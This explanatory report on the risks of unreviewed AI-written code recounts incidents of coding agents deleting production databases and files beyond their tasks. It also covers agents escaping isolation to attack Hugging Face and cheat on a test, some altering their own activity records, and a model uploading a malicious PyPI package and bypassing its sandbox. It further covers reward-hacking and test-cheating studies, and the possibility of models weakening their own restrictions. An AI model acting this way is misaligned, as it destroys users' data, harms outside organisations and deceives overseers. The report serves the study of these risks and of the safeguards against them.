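In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to Engadget's summary of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

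Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the outage as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customers got in touch about it, and calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

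Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of the December outage are more compatible than their dispute suggests. Engadget reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", which concedes that they were involved. The newspaper's sources also describe a permissions problem. Gizmodo explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. That doesn't settle whether an engineer would have chosen to, and Amazon's statement did not address that part of the report.

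Review would probably have helped, because a colleague who saw a plan to delete a live environment would have had an obvious reason to object. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that it was not required before.

A separate dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that one kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to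 a later Fortune article (2026).

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying fault was in its own systems, which let one team's error spread too far. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

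The note and the reply may both be accurate, because they cover different periods. Fortune says the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's reply covers outages over about a week. Outsiders can't check either, since Amazon has not published the note or its investigations. If Amazon's account is right, a person took the action in the March case, so it isn't an example of an agent exceeding its task. The useful check would then have been to compare the tool's advice with current documentation.

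### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and most recent backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Both PocketOS and Railway, which hosted the database, have published detailed accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When the agent found that a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

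The agent needed a key to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identification number. That volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane had to restore the service from a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

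This looks like both overreach and an honest mistake. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a key that Crane had saved for another purpose. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is no more reliable than the Replit agent's, but it fits the task the agent was working on.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion and agrees with most of what Crane wrote about it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly by a program took effect immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered all the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests.

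Crane wrote that every Railway key gave unlimited access. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed, but admits that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious and led people towards the broadest type. The disagreement matters for deciding who was at fault, but on either account the agent had far more access than the task required.

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the request. An attentive person would have noticed the word "delete" and might well have refused. But the ID didn't show whether the volume was a test copy or the live one, so someone who shared the agent's assumption could have approved it. Code review wouldn't have covered the request.

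### Later cases in 2026

Newer models have caused similar accidents. In July, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one. Backups restored only some of the data. Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the danger of giving an agent unlimited rights.

A month later, an agent deleted about 700 GB of developer Sebastien Guillemot's data while testing a safeguard against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Guillemot had asked Claude Fable for a script to delete temporary files left by other agents. Fable proposed a check for files still in use, but Guillemot found the resulting code too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script.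 Anthropic's safety system flagged the work as risky and switched it to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8, which ran the test that deleted the data, including a week's work.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, but nobody knows whether Fable would have run the test more safely. Reviewing the finished script in a pull request would have come too late, since the damage happened during testing. Running the test in a sandbox that held only dummy files would have prevented the damage.

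A deletion reported in September was more clearly accidental. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a developer had asked an agent to repair software for analysing stock options, which included rebuilding a testing environment. That environment contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear in a second place. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project, where it deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes.

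Asking for approval might not have prevented the accident, because deleting an old test folder is a normal part of rebuilding one. To see the danger, the user would have needed to know that the folder contained junctions and that the agent's method would follow them. The accident also made the project's Git history unrecoverable. Developers discussing the case on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup, which would have preserved the history despite the deletion.

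In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished edit of a television series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the backup system had failed, so editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Nobody has said publicly what the agent's job was, and it may not have been a coding agent.

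## Could a model use unreviewed code to pursue aims of its own?

The agents that deleted PocketOS's database and Guillemot's files seem to have been trying to complete their assigned tasks. Accidental flaws can turn up anywhere, but a misaligned model with a goal of its own could put harmful code where it served that goal and where people were least likely to look.

In March 2026, Anthropic was not seeing models use unreviewed code to pursue aims of their own in practice, so the concern rests mostly on an argument about what could go wrong. Several serious incidents during security tests that summer have challenged that argument somewhat from both sides.

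### Five steps and some arithmetic

For unread code to give a model influence beyond its task, five things have to happen:

1. The model produces code that serves an aim nobody intended.
2. Someone accepts the code.
3. The code runs with enough privilege to advance the aim.
4. It reaches systems outside the project.
5. Nobody notices and undoes it in time.

The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step given the earlier ones. Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures below are assumptions, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

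| Step | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| A change contains code serving an unintended aim | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Someone accepts it | 1 in 2 |
| It runs with enough privilege | 1 in 5 |
| It reaches other systems | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody notices in time | 1 in 10 |
| All five | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

If each such change had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a complete chain, a developer who accepted 1,000 of them a year would wait a million years, on average, for a complete chain. But coding agents drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, or about 1.32 billion a year at that pace. With the same chance for each, there would be an average of 1.3 complete chains a year. If the changes were independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a year would be 73%.

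Better checking would lower the average in proportion to the share of harmful changes that reviewers accept. If they accepted one in twenty instead of one in two, the average would fall to 0.13 a year, or about one every eight years.

The result depends almost entirely on the first number, which is also the least known. If no model in use has such an aim, the result is zero however much code the models write. The later numbers are also harder to estimate than they seem. Researchers have measured how often people catch accidental flaws and planted commands, but a capable model might write harmful code that looks better than an ordinary mistake.

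### Where the concern comes from

The worry dates back to Copilot's release. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the original Codex model, Chen and colleagues (2021) named over-reliance as one of the main risks, because Codex could suggest code that looked right but didn't do what the user intended. They advised "qualified operators" to review the code before running it, and warned that automation bias might become harder to prevent as models improved.

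Chen and colleagues also informally call a model misaligned if it can do what people want but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it can't. To test for misalignment, they gave Codex prompts that contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code, and the gap was wider in larger models.

Codex's imitation of buggy code is a weak kind of misalignment, since OpenAI had trained it to continue text in the most likely way and more buggy code is a likely continuation. But Chen and colleagues predicted that a much more capable model, trained on users' approval, might write harmful code that "looks good to the user even on careful inspection". Their experiment showed that a model would imitate existing flaws, not that it would conceal new ones, and they thought significant harm from the models of the time was unlikely. Khlaaf,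 Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, later described the method OpenAI had built to look for such hazards, and acknowledged that many of the effects on safety were still unknown.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) described the later steps of the chain in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper that *Science* published in 2024. They observed that AI assistants were already helping to write a substantial share of the world's code. They warned that future systems "could insert and then exploit security vulnerabilities" to control the computers behind banking, communications, armed forces and governments.

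Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons a well-meaning company might end up with such a system. The reward used in training usually captures only part of what the company wants, and training never covers every situation in which the model will be used. They gave no example of a model planting a flaw for later use, and described this as something future systems might do.

They also expected competition to push companies into cutting back on costly human checks of AI decisions, which bears on the second step. The evidence so far is against this prediction, at least for firms that track their engineers' work. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study spent more time on review after adopting agents.

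Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the 2026 edition says that loss of control might occur if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. TechInformed quotes the experts' view that AI "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out an attack of that kind over several days.

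### One model writes for millions of people

The arithmetic above treats each change as independent, but a model's faults are likely to be correlated across changes, because millions of developers use a handful of models and every copy of a model has had the same training.

Suppose a single model wrote all those pull requests, and there is a 1% chance that it has an unintended aim. If it does, one in 10,000 of its changes serves that aim. The average is still one change in a million, or 1.3 complete chains a year, but there is a 99% chance of no chains and a 1% chance of about 132 a year. An industry with this risk would probably see nothing go wrong for model after model, so a clean record is less reassuring than it would be for independent accidents.

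Correlation also makes the problem easier to catch. In the bad case, the model would write about 132,000 harmful changes a year, and a developer who recognised just one could alert everyone. The company could then withdraw the model from all its users at once. This is a strong reply to the correlation argument unless the model writes harmful code only where people rarely look.

The best evidence of shared faults concerns mistakes rather than aims. Five models from several companies invented the same 104 package names in Churilov's tests, and Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four of paddo's attempts. Both cases show that asking the same model again, or even a different one, can be a poor way to find an error.

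Leading AI companies also use their models to write much of their own software, including most of Claude Code. That program includes the rules that determine what Claude may do on a user's computer, so a misaligned model might get a chance to weaken its own restrictions or those of its successors. Human review of the riskiest changes, which the Claude Code team still requires, is therefore more important at these companies than at most others.

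### Reasons for doubt

Most of the harm people have reported seems to come from ordinary failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated nearly four in five as causing negligible or minor harm. Only 15 reports (0.4%) involved a hidden backdoor, a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

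Nobody has verified these reports, and users can't complain about a hidden backdoor until they find it, so the true share could be higher. But the complaints do show that the problem users usually run into is an agent that did too much.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* of cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. METR looked specifically for such behaviour, so the list can't be used to estimate how common it is. An agent that hides a shortcut may also have no aim beyond completing the task it was given.

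Another reason for doubt is that code changes leave a record. Git keeps every version of a project, so a developer who discovers a harmful change can usually find when it was added and remove it. Anthropic lets Claude edit a project's files in Claude Code's auto mode without a check by the permission classifier, partly because people can review those edits afterwards. These records help with flaws that do no harm until someone exploits them. They help much less with code that sends out a password on its first run, and they don't help at all if nobody looks at them. They also often don't identify the model, since a commit may name only the developer.

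The largest models run on expensive groups of specialised chips, so one could not simply copy itself to an ordinary laptop and keep running. Whoever runs those chips can also switch the model off. But the code a model writes may be tiny and can run almost anywhere, while the model stays on its company's servers. In the incidents of 2026, the models did not need to move to reach other organisations' systems.

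### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI companies test how well their models can hack, typically by having a model break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. To measure the model's full ability, the company switches off some of the safeguards in the version customers use.

In July 2026, during such tests, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

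The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the hidden answer but believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

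Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also altered small parts of their own activity records, which weakens the argument that a model's actions will always leave a reliable trail.

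OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

### Claude and the malicious package

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

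In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the PyPI registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter a company's live database.

Anthropic first attributed these cases mainly to the faulty set-up and said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation as too confident. Researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged only about 1% as real. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as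 misaligned, because the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Even so, Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. When researchers replayed the incident and told the model unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, it never went ahead with the original upload. This suggests that it had no settled aim of attacking outsiders, although weaker hints that the target was real did little to change its behavior.

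The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, assumed the company was within the scope of the exercise and carried on. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it continued in most replays, so it may have stopped only by chance. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

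Such cases appear to be rare in Anthropic's records. After finding the fourth case, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from security tests and training, and found nothing else as serious. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of the transcripts for Claude to read, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misbehaviour by Claude models.

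### How far the incidents fit the chain

| Step | OpenAI's agents | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code serves an unintended aim | They attacked outsiders in order to cheat on a test | It attacked outsiders in order to solve an exercise |
| Someone accepts the code | No developer took part | No developer took part, but 15 outside systems installed the package |
| It has enough privilege | The agents broke through isolation controls | A mistake had left the internet connection open |
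| It reaches other systems | Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems | A security company's database |
| Nobody notices in time | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack more than a week after it began | PyPI removed the package in about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from its later search |

Failed isolation made both incidents possible. Neither involved a developer accepting a suggestion without reading it, so the incidents provide no direct evidence about code review. They do show that current models can complete the other steps, and that the companies running them may not notice for days or longer.

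Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Unlike in the earlier cases, isolation had not failed, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

That case is closer to an ordinary developer's situation. Someone who runs a coding agent without a sandbox usually gives it open access to the internet and to saved keys, which the agents in the July tests had to find or force their way to. But few developers ask an agent to break into anything, which is why Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in normal use. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

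### A pull request that OpenAI did not want

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less dramatic case that is more relevant to unread code. It involved an unreleased model trained to work alone for long periods. Staff who used the model saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had added safeguards.

On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from OpenAI's account. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit a pull request on GitHub, so the model got around its sandbox restrictions and opened one.

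Six later record-breaking entries, including one submitted by Claude Opus 4.7, used the code from that pull request. The code was an improvement, nothing suggests it was harmful, and the model behind it had two conflicting sets of instructions. But the episode shows how easily the second and fourth steps can follow the first. Code left a company against the company's instructions, and other people and at least one other company's model built on it because it worked.

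Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI responded to the wrong problem, because its new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions and don't remove its tendency to make them. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, but Mowshowitz doubts that forgotten instructions caused the attempts.

### Is finishing the task an aim of its own?

People who agree on the facts of these incidents still disagree on whether the models had aims of their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this is real misalignment. Critics say the agents were only following OpenAI's instructions, but Alexander replies that misalignment was always likely to take the form of a system pursuing an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. He also cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that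 misbehaves from a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. None of the 2026 incidents involved a rogue AI in this sense.

A model that pursues only its current task may cut corners, but it has little reason to plant a flaw in a project's unread code for use months later. The scenario Bengio and colleagues describe requires an aim that lasts beyond the session or that many copies of a model share.

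The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence of shared aims. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. OpenAI also saw agents stop working on their tasks and start collecting access and credentials that others might use. Trying to finish an assigned task doesn't fully explain this behavior, though all of it served to cheat on one test and ended with that test.

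The copies did not all behave alike. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few read the messages, called the activity unethical and left, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

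After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no examples to copy, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen none.

These experiments measured cheating on tests by agents that had been told passing was enough, so the rates don't apply to ordinary projects. But the experiments do suggest another way for faults to become correlated. Agents read a project's existing code and discussion before adding to it, so if one agent takes a shortcut and nobody removes it, the next may copy it.

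### How often do current agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company writes the tests itself and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test of AI agents that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

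The table combines rates from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
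| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A test for cheating has to give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cheat at work. They also don't measure hidden aims. The agent that deleted the shared file would look much like the overreaching agents in Anthropic's incident log. But InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave in more seriously misaligned ways. A high rate of cheating may therefore also be a warning of more serious misalignment.

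The immediate danger for a developer who doesn't read the code is that an agent can cheat by writing a program that passes every test without doing what the developer asked. A developer who relies on the tests will accept it. How often that happens probably depends heavily on the model, since the worst model in Gray Swan's test cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best.

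## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and by how much?

Choosing a model that rarely cheats is one safeguard, but even the best models write insecure code and sometimes do more than they were asked. Developers can add other safeguards when the model writes the code, when someone accepts it, when it runs, and after it is in use. Early safeguards can keep a flaw out of the program. Later ones mostly limit the damage, but some work even when nobody knows why the model went wrong.

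### Asking for secure code

The easiest safeguard is to ask for secure code in the request. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* tested this by giving four agents the same 450 tasks twice, first with no mention of security and then with a request for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Agent | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in share that worked |
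|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

The reminder helped three of the agents a great deal, with almost no loss of function. But 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were still vulnerable, down from 72%. The reminder did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which customer details a page may reveal. The developer has to state such policies, because an agent can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't been given.

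Older models gained less. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an instruction to follow security best practices lowered the average vulnerability rate of five models only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *CodeAssay* (2026) found no consistent fall in scanner warnings across seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may gain more because they follow instructions better, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result shows that not every recent model benefits.

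*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* tested Claude Code and Codex by having each build 100 web applications twice, the second time with an added paragraph of security requirements such as parameterised queries and strong password storage. Scanner warnings per application fell by about a third with both tools, and serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Many of the warnings that disappeared concerned missing browser protections and cookie settings, and nobody checked which ones an attacker could exploit.

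The same paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages each application used directly, from about three to six. Serious warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344, although the rate per package did not rise. The agents seem to have treated some requirements as features to build. Among comparable JavaScript applications that had no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it. The paragraph also nearly doubled Claude Code's median building time, from three minutes to almost six.

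Developers may be able to avoid most of the package warnings by naming the libraries they want. Twelve of the JavaScript applications happened to use only simpler alternatives to three troublesome packages, and none of them had a serious package warning. The other 67 averaged about five such warnings. Twelve is a small sample, and the pattern was found only after the experiment.

Detailed security requirements can also raise the share of working programs that are secure by reducing the number that work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested such requirements on 28 attempts at tasks from BaxBench, the benchmark in which researchers attack finished web applications. With the requirements, 86% of working solutions resisted every attack, compared with 65% without a security reminder. But the number of solutions that were both working and secure was almost the same,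 at 18 with the requirements and 17 without, which implies that 21 solutions worked with them and 26 without. When an agent wrote the code, the results in two web frameworks also imply a loss of five working solutions each. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a developer who adds strict requirements should test that the program still works.

The code already in a project also affects how well instructions work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that a general security hint reduced, but did not stop, agents' copying of nearby insecure code. In its C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's security score was 100% when the surrounding code was secure and 68% when it was not. Fixing an unsafe function may therefore also make later code safer.

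### Training models to write secure code

Training could teach coding agents to write secure code without being asked. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared a more secure agent with a less secure one. Even when its code worked, the less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test for the security risks a request raised.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on examples of security planning, secure coding and security testing. After this training, one version received a reward of 0.5 for code that passed only the functional tests and 1 for code that also passed the security tests, whereas training on functional tests alone would reward both equally.

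The best versions raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench. On SusVibes, a set of feature requests from real projects, the gain was 11.5 points for types of flaw that the training had not covered. General programming also improved, by up to 4.1 points on a standard benchmark. Security training therefore doesn't have to make code less likely to work, although it did in one version trained with hints about specific flaws. The experiment used one fairly small model, and the gains might be smaller in a leading model whose plans already address security more often. Developers who rent a model can't apply this training themselves.

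### Scanning the code and fixing what it finds

Automated scanners look for known patterns of insecure code, and an agent can try to fix whatever they report. Surikov tested automated revision on the four Claude models whose first drafts he had scanned. A second model reviewed each draft, and the original model then rewrote it. Scanner warnings fell by 42% on average, and by 57% when the original model also saw the warnings from CodeQL and Bandit.

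The study used the same two scanners to evaluate the rewritten code, so some of the extra improvement may come from code that avoids their warnings without being safer. It also checked only that the code was valid Python, so it would have missed any loss of function. Between 15% and 22% of the rewrites introduced a new type of warning, which is a good reason to scan again after every fix.

False alarms are the main drawback of scanning, because developers who see too many start to ignore the warnings. Surikov cites work by Agrawal and Ahi in which a language model sorted a scanner's warnings and removed 91% of the false ones. That would save a lot of effort if the model kept the warnings about real flaws. Scanners are also poorly suited to finding broken access control, the most common problem in Deng and colleagues' vibe-coded applications, because they usually have no information about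 who is supposed to see what.

### How many flaws do AI reviewers catch?

An AI reviewer can reason about what a code change is meant to do, so it can find flaws that match no known pattern. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The AI reviewers received the change and the rest of the project, and had to explain the flaw correctly. The table shows five of the eight models tested.

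| Reviewer | Vulnerabilities found | Estimated cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

Finding three-quarters of these vulnerabilities is impressive, since all of them had made it into the projects. But reviewers could list several problems, and the first problem Claude Opus 5.5 listed was the vulnerability in question in only about half of cases. In 68% of misses, the reviewer commented on the right file but described a different problem, which could send a developer to fix the wrong thing. The test doesn't measure false alarms, because the changes may contain other real flaws.

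Specialised tools did not always help. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities than the same model working without it, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent found 7.7 points more, at about ten times the typical cost.

AI reviewers have also become much better at finding ordinary bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewer found 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only later. The 64.2% figure is more useful to a team that already reviews its code, because it suggests an AI reviewer can catch many of the bugs that people miss.

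Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Reviewers also did worse on large, mixed changes. An instruction to explore the project more thoroughly improved results by 5.8% and raised costs by 10%. Using several agents helped less and cost over five times as much.

The choice of tool matters too. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best of nine systems, most of them built on older models, detected only about a third of known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team could easily be pleased with its comments and not notice how many bugs it missed.

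### Can an AI reviewer decide alone?

A team that lets an AI reviewer approve changes needs it to reject bad code without blocking much good code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check found 55 wrong.

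At the highest effort setting in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, Sonnet 5.5 accepted 49% and Haiku 5.5 accepted 51%. At low effort, the three accepted between 65% and 78%. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct fix in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Opus cost about nine cents per review on average and Haiku about half a cent.

These fixes were harder to judge than most code because the researchers chose incorrect fixes that had passed the tests. For 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them was defensible. A review that costs nine cents is still worth having as an extra check, but it is too unreliable to be the only one.

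### Do reviewers share the author's blind spots?

paddo's objection that several reviews by one model aren't independent may also apply to different models from one family. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such models share blind spots because they learned from much the same data. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of flaws get past both. If they always miss the same flaws, 30% do.

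In the test on 265 vulnerabilities, all eight models missed the same 23. If each model had missed vulnerabilities independently at its own rate, almost certainly none would have escaped all eight. But some flaws are hard for any reviewer to find, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share a particular blind spot. People probably wrote most of the flaws, and if so, the test can't show whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

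Song (2026) came closer to testing this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Only a third of the items were code, and some records of Claude's reviews are incomplete.

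Models differ in which flaws they avoid when writing code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the best agent produced working, secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six agents did so for 198. Some of that gain comes from having six attempts at each task, but it also supports using a reviewer from a different company. This is hard to test on real pull requests because public records usually name the product and not the model behind it (*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

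AI reviews can also change what people look for. Yang, He and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time. It might help reviewers to read the code before the AI's comments, so that they form their own view first.

### Saving human review for risky changes

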